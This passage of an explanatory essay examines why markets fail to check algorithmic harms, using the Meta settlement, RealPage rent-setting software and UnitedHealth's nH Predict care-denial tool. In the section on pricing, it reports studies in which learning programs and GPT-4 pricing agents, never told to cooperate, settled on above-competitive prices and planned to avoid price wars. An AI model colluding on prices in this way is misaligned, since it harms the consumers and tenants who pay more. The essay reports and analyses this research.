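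Competition therefore works against safety here. Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on dissatisfied customers leaving for a better rival, but Meta's time limit benefits rivals without one. The companies are in much the same position as the two friends with the app. Each might accept limits if all the others did, but none wants to go first. Platformer called this a prisoner's dilemma and argued that Congress should set the rules, not a "social media cartel".

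It is still odd for a company to offer to pay more if its competitors behave well. Spread over ten years, $5.3 billion is $530 million a year, or 0.26% of Meta's 2025 revenue, and Meta could easily recover that by keeping a little of the teenagers' time that would otherwise go to TikTok. Or Meta may expect its rivals to refuse, which would make the condition a 30% discount on the headline figure. Either way, the states now have a strong reason to pursue Meta's competitors, because success would release Meta's $5.3 billion and bring in at least as much again. Scientific American quoted the view that TikTok and YouTube have "every incentive to join in" to avoid a lawsuit of their own.

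### The $25 billion penalty in New Mexico

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement. Its attorney general had brought a second case, over what Meta told Facebook users about privacy and, later, about content moderation. On 25 September 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled users about their data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that the jury counted 43,899,720 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, each with a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum penalty was therefore $219 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $569 per violation.

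This is 41% of Meta's net income for 2025, and nearly twice what the company must unconditionally pay the participating states, although New Mexico has less than 1% of the American population. The difference is mostly because the penalty, like Taiwan's fines for scam ads, applies to each violation. One misleading sentence on a platform with millions of users can count as millions of violations.

Meta said in its October filing that it intended to appeal, had set aside an undisclosed sum, and might have to post a bond. The court had not yet decided whether to order changes to Facebook.

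Until Meta pays or wins, the judgment grows by 15% a year, or $3.75 billion, which is more than $10 million a day. Delay normally helps a defendant, but at this rate it leaves Meta worse off. With simple interest, a two-year appeal would raise the bill to $32.5 billion, which is worth $26.9 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. An appeal would still make financial sense if Meta saw more than about a 7% chance of overturning the whole penalty, leaving aside lawyers' fees and the cost of the bond.

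The interest runs only from the judgment, so it does nothing about the years before a case reaches court. It also makes the wrong the jury found, deceiving people, more expensive. A company can reduce that risk by making its service match its promises or, more cheaply, by promising less and publishing less about safety.

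## Rent-setting software and other pricing algorithms

RealPage, a Texas company, sells rent-setting software to landlords. They have good reason to like it and they pay well for it, whereas Meta's users pay Meta nothing. If the US Justice Department is right, the software harms the landlords' tenants. The software, sold as YieldStar and later as AI Revenue Management, recommends a rent every day for each type of apartment in a building. Landlords used the two products for about three million apartments.

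### How the software recommended a rent

The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the amended version of its complaint, describes the process from RealPage's internal documents and testimony. Prosecutors chose the quotations, and RealPage later settled without admitting wrongdoing. According to the complaint, a recommendation took five steps:

1. Every night RealPage collected private data from landlords, including the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the terms of the lease and the number of people who had applied. Other RealPage products supplied the same kind of data, so the company could see more than 16 million apartments, many of them in buildings that did not use the pricing software.
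2. For each floor plan, a group of similar apartments, the software picked competing buildings nearby. It used their signed leases to work out the lowest and highest rents in the local market.
3. It forecast vacancies and applications, and recommended a new rent if leasing was ahead of the forecast or behind it. If rivals' rents had risen, it could recommend an increase even when leasing was on target.
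4. To decide the size of the change, it estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, again using rivals' leases.
5. A property manager accepted the recommendation, kept the previous day's rent or entered a different one. The software then priced each apartment, charging more for a good view, for example, or for a lease that would end when many other apartments were due to become vacant.

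Landlords can look up rivals' advertised rents themselves, but the rents tenants agree to when they renew a lease are not public. RealPage told landlords that without its data they would be pricing renewals "in the dark".

Several rules also limited price cuts. The software never recommended a rent below the lowest in the local market, though it could go above the highest. If it predicted that a building could not reach its target occupancy, a feature called revenue protection reduced the target instead of the rent, and landlords could not turn this off. Once a floor plan reached its target, the software recommended the highest rent that rivals charged, even if some apartments were empty. A feature called the governor recommended the best rent for the day if it would bring in more revenue than the day before, and the recent average if it would bring in less.

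The governor is the hardest of these to explain as a service to an individual landlord, because it sometimes recommended a rent that the software had calculated was not the best one for that building. There is a possible innocent reason: daily estimates are noisy, and no landlord wants to cut rents after one slow Tuesday. But a rule meant to smooth out noise should hold back increases as much as cuts. (The software did cap some increases at 5%.)

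Landlords could refuse a recommendation, but RealPage made refusing more work than accepting. A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and write a business justification for each. A RealPage adviser reviewed the rejections and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. The software also had an auto-accept setting, which by default approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week.

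Between 2017 and mid-2023, landlords set 40 to 50% of new rents within 1% of the software's recommendation, the only range RealPage counted as acceptance. More than 85% were within 5%, or $75 on a $1,500 apartment. The software therefore strongly influenced rents without dictating them.

### Two landlords on one street

Suppose two landlords, A and B, each own a building of 100 apartments on the same street, and 180 tenants want to live there. If both charge the same rent, each gets 90 tenants. If one charges $100 less, it fills all 100 apartments and the other gets 80. Their monthly revenues are:

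| | B charges $2,000 | B charges $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2,000 | A: $180,000, B: $180,000 | A: $160,000, B: $190,000 |
| A charges $1,900 | A: $190,000, B: $160,000 | A: $171,000, B: $171,000 |

Each landlord earns more at $1,900 whatever the other charges, so competition brings both rents down. If software keeps both at $2,000, each landlord earns $9,000 a month more than under competition, and the tenants together pay $18,000 more.

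Either landlord could still override the software and cut rents. That would earn an extra $10,000 a month, or about $333 a day, until the other responded. But the cheaper leases would enter RealPage's data the same night. If the other building matched the cut the next day, the first landlord would then earn $300 a day less than before the cut and be worse off overall by the third day. Real rents adjust more slowly, because most tenants are in the middle of a lease. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

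The condition for market discipline most clearly missing here is a better rival, since a tenant who finds $2,000 too much will find the same rent down the street. Tenants also can't see the harm, because they know their rent but not what it would have been without the software. When Instacart tested different prices on its shoppers, they could at least compare screens. In 595 American zip codes, five or fewer landlords manage more than half of the apartments in multi-unit buildings, so RealPage could cover most of these apartments in a neighbourhood with only a few customers.

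Competition between software companies doesn't help tenants, because landlords choose the product that earns them the most. In 2021 a prospective client asked why RealPage's software cost three times as much as a rival's. A RealPage employee pointed to the company's private lease data and said several large landlords had turned down the rival product even when it was free.

### What happened to rents

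RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, responded that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. This is plausible, since software that detects weak demand quickly might well cut rents sooner than a manager who sets them by habit.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested both accounts. They used old surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software and when, and matched this to rents and occupancy in 37,216 buildings from 2005 to 2019. They compared users with non-users in the same city whose buildings were of similar quality. If the software makes landlords more responsive, users should charge lower rents in a recession and higher rents in a boom. If it makes them coordinate, users' rents should never be lower.

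| | Users' rents | Users' occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for responsive pricing in a recession | Lower | Higher |
| Prediction for responsive pricing in a boom | Higher | Lower |
| Prediction for coordinated pricing | Same or higher | Lower |
| Result for 2008 to 2010, a recession | Lower | Higher |
| Result for 2014 to 2016, a recovery | Higher | Lower |

The recession result is strong evidence for RealPage's reply. The recovery result fits both accounts, so Calder-Wang and Kim ran two further tests for coordination. First, they compared the software's users in neighbourhoods where few other buildings had it with its users in neighbourhoods where many did. Users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments where the software was more common. Responsive pricing should move rents and occupancy in the same direction in this comparison, so it can't explain this pattern by itself,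 although higher costs in those neighbourhoods could.

In the second test, Calder-Wang and Kim used data from ten cities to estimate how renters choose between apartments. From this they calculated the markup that would maximise each building's own profit and the markup that would maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same software. Subtracting a markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. If the theory behind the markup is correct, this cost should not depend on things that affect only demand, such as how many similar apartments are nearby. Among users of the same software, maximising joint profit fitted the data better than maximising individual profit, but they found no significant coordination between users of different products.

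Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that the extra markup in 2019 was $25 a month per apartment. In slides from six days later, they gave $53 without explaining the change. Across the 4.2 million apartments priced with rent-setting software, these estimates amount to $1.3 billion to $2.7 billion a year.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024), estimated a higher cost of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Its figure for Atlanta was $181 a month, according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024). The Council assumed that landlords coordinated and did not test whether they did.

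The method, described in its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), depends on how many tenants leave when rent goes up. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 4.79% of its tenants, because they can go next door. If every building does so, each loses only 1.93%. Call this percentage e. A landlord with cost c per apartment maximises profit at a rent of

c / (1 − 1/e)

The Council assumed that e falls in a straight line from 4.79 to 1.93 as the share of apartments using the software rises. When a quarter of apartments use it, e is about 4.08. An apartment that costs the landlord $1,000 a month would then rent for $1,325 instead of $1,264, or 4.9% more.

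RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). More importantly, the Council took both percentages from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so the two estimates don't confirm each other. Calder-Wang and Kim's later slides give the percentages as 3.26 and 1.30, which shows how uncertain these inputs are.

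The economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that the gain from coordination should be small because most apartment buildings are nearly full. Average occupancy in the ten cities was 94.8%. As PYMNTS explained, a landlord with few empty apartments can't take in many of a rival's tenants. In the example of the two landlords, suppose there are 190 tenants instead of 180. Each building then has 95 tenants and takes in $190,000 at a rent of $2,000. A landlord who cuts the rent to $1,900 fills the last five apartments but still takes in $190,000, so neither landlord has a reason to cut rents, even without the software.

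The three estimates range from roughly 2% to 5% of the average rent in those cities, which was $1,431. A tenant would probably not notice the difference, but it adds up to between $300 and $840 a year. None of the estimates proves that anyone broke the law. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithm and said they could not explain how the coordination came about.

The complaint says that the software resisted rent cuts in weak markets, while the study found that users of the software cut rents faster in the recession of 2008 to 2010. Both may be right, because the study's data end in 2019, RealPage launched AI Revenue Management in 2020, and most of the complaint's examples date from 2022 and 2023.

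### The settlement and the judgments

Prosecutors sued RealPage in August 2024, after a 2022 investigation by ProPublica and dozens of lawsuits by tenants, and added six large landlords in January 2025. The case continued under the Trump administration until RealPage settled on 24 November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms. RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent
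- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease
- avoid local models, since its existing ones may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all
- let recommendations fall as far below the market's lowest rent as they can rise above its highest, with the landlord setting the limit
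- stop artificially lowering the number of apartments a building aims to let
- end its surveys of landlords, and keep pricing strategy out of its meetings with them
- pay for a monitor for three years and let the government inspect its code.

The rule on meetings responds to some of the most damaging evidence in the complaint. At an online meeting in May 2021, representatives of 15 landlords spent about a quarter of an hour telling each other their plans for rent increases and discounts. One of them asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?"

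The data rules have exceptions. For example, if a building doesn't have two years of its own leases, the software may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

In its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules for competing landlords. The government replied that the settlement fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*), and the judge approved it that month (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). But the ten states that had joined the federal lawsuit were not part of the settlement, and North Carolina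 told WSOC-TV in May 2026 that its own case against RealPage was still active.

Landlords settled separately. In March 2026 the same court approved a judgment against Greystar, the largest of them, which manages more than 820,000 apartments. Greystar may no longer use software that relies on competitors' private data. In June the court entered a judgment against LivCor, which had agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The Justice Department proposed a judgment for Willow Bridge in July and one for Pinnacle in September. The proposed Pinnacle judgment is stricter in one respect than the terms for RealPage. It would bar Pinnacle from using any outside pricing software trained on other landlords' data, however old, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

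*Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* (Rico, 2025) reported that Greystar had agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action by tenants and $7 million to nine states. More than two dozen management companies had reached settlements by then. Greystar's $57 million is about $70 for each apartment it manages, which equals one month of extra rent by the Council's estimate. That comparison doesn't fairly measure Greystar's gain, because not all of those apartments used the software and most of the rent goes to the buildings' owners. But the owners' gain also matters for deterrence, because they decide whether to keep paying for such software.

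Tenants who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so the private lawsuits could in principle have cost the industry billions. They may cost less, partly because of a ruling on how to judge the software. American courts treat ordinary price-fixing as illegal in itself but judge less obvious arrangements by the "rule of reason", which requires weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court in the tenants' case chose the rule of reason, partly because landlords had joined at different times, had not delegated their pricing completely and faced no enforcement. This choice made the case harder to win, which reduced the expected penalty.

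Legislators have gone further than the courts. California and New York passed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia, Seattle, San Francisco and Minneapolis have moved to restrict it.

### Business as usual?

The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". This seems right for landlords' daily routine, since the software is still on sale and still recommends a rent every morning. RealPage said that the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned" and would not disrupt its clients' operations.

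In a 2019 plan, RealPage put its revenue from pricing software at $100 million a year. It gave up none of that revenue under the federal settlement. A company considering a similar product would probably conclude that it may have to change the product one day but can keep what it has earned.

Taft's claim is less convincing about the product itself. RealPage charged more than its rivals because of its private data, and one of its employees compared a competitor's software, which lacked such data, to a "Ferrari without an engine". RealPage can no longer use that data to recommend a rent. If its salespeople were right about what the data was worth, landlords should now be less willing to pay the higher price. If landlords keep paying it, either the data mattered less than RealPage told them or the software still helps them coordinate in some other way.

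It is too early to know how the changes have affected rents. Most leases last a year, and RealPage made some of the changes before it settled, so there is no clear date for a before-and-after comparison. Rents also depend on how many new apartments are being built. A useful study would compare buildings that used the software with similar buildings nearby that did not, as Calder-Wang and Kim did for earlier years.

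Their results give some reason to doubt that limits on data will be enough. Users of Lease Rent Options, a rival product owned by a different company until 2017, mostly typed in information about competitors by hand, whereas YieldStar relied on a shared pool of private leases. Some of what users typed in may also have been private, since landlords often phoned each other to ask. Yet the test favoured joint profit over individual profit among these users too, though the evidence was stronger for YieldStar.

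### Higher prices without shared data

Pricing software can produce the same result by accident if it ignores competitors. In the example of the two landlords, a building that raises its rent from $1,900 to $2,000 on its own goes from 90 tenants to 80. If the other building raises its rent at the same time, both keep 90. A program that uses data only from its own building would then estimate that the increase lost no tenants, and would have no reason to reverse it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies programs of this general kind, which estimate demand from a model that leaves something out and then choose the price that looks best. It uses Calder-Wang and Kim's model of the rental market to check whether the result holds in a realistic setting.

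Programs can also learn to collude. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs had data on past prices but could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They typically ended up with 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Each program had in effect learned to punish the other for undercutting it. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

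This took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market where nothing else changed. At one price a day it would take centuries, though a company could train its program in a simulation first. Evidence from real markets is therefore important. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. After stations adopted the software, prices rose where two stations competed, but not where a station had no local rival. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without rivals should have raised their prices too.

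An early version of the paper estimated that profit margins rose 28% where two competing stations had both adopted the software, and found no change where only one had. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. But the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' prices, so they may have misclassified some stations.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has accused Amazon of using an algorithm to raise other shops' prices as well as its own. According to its 2023 lawsuit, a system called Project Nessie predicted which price increases competitors would match, and Amazon made those increases and kept them in place once the others had followed. The FTC alleges that this brought in more than $1 billion, and that Amazon switched Nessie off at times of greater public scrutiny, such as its Prime Day sales.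 If so, Amazon thought that attention from customers and the press could hurt it, and avoided that risk by pausing the algorithm instead of abandoning it.

Amazon says that the FTC has mischaracterised Nessie. It says the project was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, did not work as intended, and ended years ago. The FTC says Amazon last used it in 2019. In 2024 the judge dismissed some of the claims states had brought alongside the FTC but let the FTC's claims go ahead. He later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

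The Amazon case may be harder to fit into existing law than the RealPage case. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, and the landlords who sent their data to the same company had at least each signed a contract with it. Shops that only match Amazon's prices have not agreed to anything, so the FTC relies on its broader power to stop unfair methods of competition.

Language models could make this kind of pricing available to small firms. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told pairs of GPT-4 agents to set prices for competing products and seek long-term profit. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, far faster than Calvano's programs. Small differences in the instructions affected how high prices went. Agents charged less when reminded that lower prices usually sell more units,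 but their prices were still above the competitive level. The agents' written plans also mentioned avoiding a price war. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how high today's models would set prices.

People can end up coordinating even when they make the final decision themselves. In an experiment reported in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), participants ran competing firms and received advice from a biased algorithm. They couldn't communicate, but they aligned their decisions around the advice and kept to it. The experiment used small groups and a game with a known end, so its conditions were closer to those of a few competing start-ups than to those of a city's landlords. But it suggests that giving landlords the right to reject a recommendation, as the RealPage settlement does, won't necessarily make them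 compete.

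## Algorithms that help health insurers deny care

A health insurer can earn more by paying for less care if it receives the same sum for each patient either way. More than half of the people on Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, now belong to plans that work like this, called Medicare Advantage. The government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care, whereas in traditional Medicare the government pays hospitals and nursing homes for the care they provide.

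### Why a denied day of care is money kept

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, explains how the government sets the payment. Each year an insurer bids its expected cost per member per month, and the government compares the bid with a county benchmark. If the bid is higher, members or other payers cover the difference. If it is lower, part of the difference goes back to the government and the rest pays for extra benefits. After that, the insurer's income for the year hardly depends on how much care it covers, so if a member spends ten fewer days in a nursing home, the insurer keeps what those days would have cost.

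Care after a hospital stay is expensive. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The average was $24,000 for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital.

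Some of an insurer's savings may reach its members, because the next year's bid reflects past costs and a lower bid pays for more extra benefits. Federal rules also require plans to spend at least 85% of their revenue on care and quality improvement or refund the shortfall. A fixed payment can also prevent waste. A nursing home paid by the day has a reason to prolong a stay, and a shorter stay does harm only if the patient needed a longer one. Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients did as well as others, or better, with less of this care.

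Members can't easily avoid strict plans. They choose a plan while they are fairly well, and they can compare its dental cover and gym membership but not how strictly it reviews nursing-home stays. A plan that saves money on those stays can offer a better gym membership, so competition for healthy members may reward strictness. Someone who discovers in hospital how strict their plan is can return to traditional Medicare later, but in most states the companies that sell supplementary cover can then refuse people who are ill.

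Hospitals have more leverage. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a survey in which 19% of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in 2023.

### From an estimate to a discharge date

In 2020, UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays, for about $2.5 billion. It has since renamed the business Home & Community Care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier patients. It estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, how likely they are to return to hospital, where similar patients went next,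 and how many days they will stay.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of what happens next:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies for a nursing home.
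2. On each date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators cannot deny care.
3. The medical director, a licensed physician, applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records and decides.
4. If coverage is to end, the patient receives a written notice and can appeal.

naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says that the directors do not rely on nH Predict and that nobody uses it to deny care.

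Critics say the estimate worked as a deadline. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, described internal documents, first reported by the health news site STAT, that set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, one patient could stay longer only if another left early. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, but the claim is specific enough for the company to refute if it is wrong.

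An accurate forecast can still be a bad target. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 14 days in a nursing home and half need 20. An estimate of 17 days is right on average. But if the insurer stops paying for everyone at 17 days, half the patients lose three days they need and the other half are covered for three days they don't need, though the total number of days covered may look generous. The estimate is also based on how long earlier patients stayed, which is a proxy metric for how long they needed to stay. If a previous insurer cut a stay short, the database records the shorter stay.

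UnitedHealth's account and the critics' could both be accurate. A physician may sign every denial while the software influences which patients come up for review and when. A patient whose case reaches a medical director on day 17 instead of day 25 can lose coverage eight days sooner. The important unknown is how often the directors kept approving coverage for patients who had passed the estimated date.

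### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the insurance business of UnitedHealth Group, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken paid roughly $12,000 to $14,000 a month himself until he died a year later, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). In November 2023, his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota on behalf of all members in the same position.

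Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the company knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it isn't an error rate for the software or for denials in general. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctors send records that were missing the first time. The 0.2% looks too low for this kind of care, since patients appealed many times that share of denials in later government data.

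In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the other two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on anyone's medical needs. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the insurer's legal exposure comes from what it told people.

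The plaintiffs won access to much of the evidence in 2026. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about:

- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- any savings on post-hospital care that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
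- the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who make recommendations about such care
- the company's internal AI review board, and government investigations of its use of AI for these claims.

The order goes back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The judge deferred the central question of whether the tool decides coverage.

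The plaintiffs' main measure of damages is overpayment. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members would have paid less for their plans had they known about nH Predict. On 1 September, the District Court's *Minute Entry* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that courts cannot second-guess prices a regulator has approved. Many members pay no premium beyond what the government pays for them, so damages based on overpayment might be small even if the plaintiffs win. The plaintiffs have also proposed compensation for the broken promises themselves, which could cover more of the harm.

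The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to represent all affected members, and set December 2027 as the earliest time for a trial. The judge has since extended some deadlines. The claims go back to November 2019, so a dollar that UnitedHealth saved then and invested at 10% a year would grow to about $2.14 by December 2027.

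### What the denial figures can prove

The Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The investigators' figures concern prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve care before it starts. The Lokken case is about ending stays that have already begun, so the figures are only indirectly relevant to it.

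UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. During this period, naviHealth took over this work and UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its reviews, but the pandemic also changed who went to nursing homes and on what terms. The staff report calls its data troubling whether software or human discretion produced the denials. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose 54% between 2020 and 2022 after training sessions for human reviewers, which suggests that a company can refuse more care without a new algorithm.

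The documents provide more evidence about motive. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that was supposed to speed up approvals. The minutes of a committee meeting record faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", attributed to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials before sending them, or to find patients it could refuse with little risk of a successful appeal. The documents do not show which use the group had in mind.

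CVS estimated that denying requests for inpatient care saved it more than $660 million in 2018, mostly from denied admissions. In 2022 it shelved a plan to require fewer approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Meta's revenue guardrail for scam ads worked similarly. CVS also tested a model built to maximise approvals, but it approved too many cases the company thought it should deny. The rate of these "mistake" approvals was ten times higher for care after a hospital stay than for hospital admissions.

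*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026 by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for skilled nursing care that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the denials that its members appealed, according to Healthcare Dive.

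Insurers reversed about 17% of all their denials, since patients appealed 18% and won 95% of those appeals. The other 83% include an unknown number of mistakes. When the inspector general's staff reviewed a sample of denials of all kinds from 2019, they judged that 13% should have been approved. Their review is better evidence than the appeals because it included denials that nobody had appealed. It suggests that most denials follow the rules, although nursing-home denials may be wrong more often than average.

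AHIP, the insurers' association, said that many denials result from faulty paperwork and that care after hospital stays is notoriously wasteful. Missing paperwork could explain why an insurer reverses nearly every denial once the documents arrive, but it doesn't easily explain why denial rates ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another, unless their doctors and hospitals differ greatly in how well they fill in forms. KFF offered another explanation for the reversals. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant each one.

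### A thousand wrongful denials

Simple arithmetic shows why giving in can be cheap. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 nursing-home stays that would each have cost it $16,000, or $16 million in total. A fraction a of the patients appeal, and a fraction w of those win and receive the care. The insurer keeps a share 1 − aw of the money. Each row of the table applies a different estimate of a and w to the same 1,000 denials:

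| | Appeal rate | Appeals won | Denials that stand | Savings kept | Penalty per lost appeal that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged in the Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 998 | $16.0m | $8.9m |
| All Medicare Advantage denials, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 904 | $14.5m | $151,000 |
| Nursing-home requests, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 829 | $13.3m | $78,000 |

In the last row, the insurer loses 95% of appeals but still keeps 83% of the savings. Winning every appeal would add only $2.7 million. The appeal rate matters far more. If every patient appealed and 95% of them won, the insurer would keep just $800,000.

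The last column applies the deterrence formula without the delay. An insurer that loses an appeal normally pays only for the care it already owed, so it is no worse off than if it had approved the request. In the last row, removing the gain from denying care would require the insurer to pay an extra $78,000 for each lost appeal, nearly five times the cost of the stay.

The example leaves out several costs. An insurer that refuses to pay for a nursing home may have to pay for nurses to visit the patient at home instead, handling appeals takes staff time, and angry hospitals may leave the insurer's network. The example also assumes that every denial is wrongful, which isn't true of any insurer. But wrongful denials can save an insurer money even if nobody intends them. A manager who watches total spending will see that denials reduce it, but the figures won't show that some patients who never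 appealed went home too early.

So few people appeal partly because the patients are old and have just left hospital, and their families must quickly choose between gathering medical records and arranging care at home. Winning may not settle the matter either, because the insurer can end coverage again later. In 2026 two senators asked insurers how often this happens. Their letter to Humana, published in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, also requested the number of notices ending nursing-home stays and the results of appeals against them, which are the figures that would most directly test the allegations about nH Predict.

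### Rules that put a doctor in charge

A federal rule that took effect in January 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules and lets them use their own criteria only where those rules aren't fully established. In February, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained how the rule applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end coverage based on the prediction alone and must consider the patient's own condition.

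The rule did not produce an obvious fall in denials. Humana refused 6.3% of requests for skilled nursing care in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, five months after the rule began. The rate might have risen further without the rule, but it is hard to call the rule a success. Regulators also lack the data to enforce it well. CMS started a pilot in 2026 to collect figures by type of service and expects to require them from 2027, though KFF thinks they will not be available for several years.

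California passed a law in 2024 that allows only licensed clinicians, not AI tools, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas adopted their own restrictions in 2025. These laws mostly affect private insurance for working-age people, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

It is also unclear how much a clinician's signature protects patients. UnitedHealth says physicians already make all of its denials. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, doctors made those decisions without anyone reading the files. Insurers would find it harder to meet a minimum review requirement, or avoid a penalty linked to reversed denials, with a signature alone. The Senate investigators recommended measures closer to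 these, namely audits of insurers whose denial rates jump and stronger safeguards against software unduly influencing reviewers.

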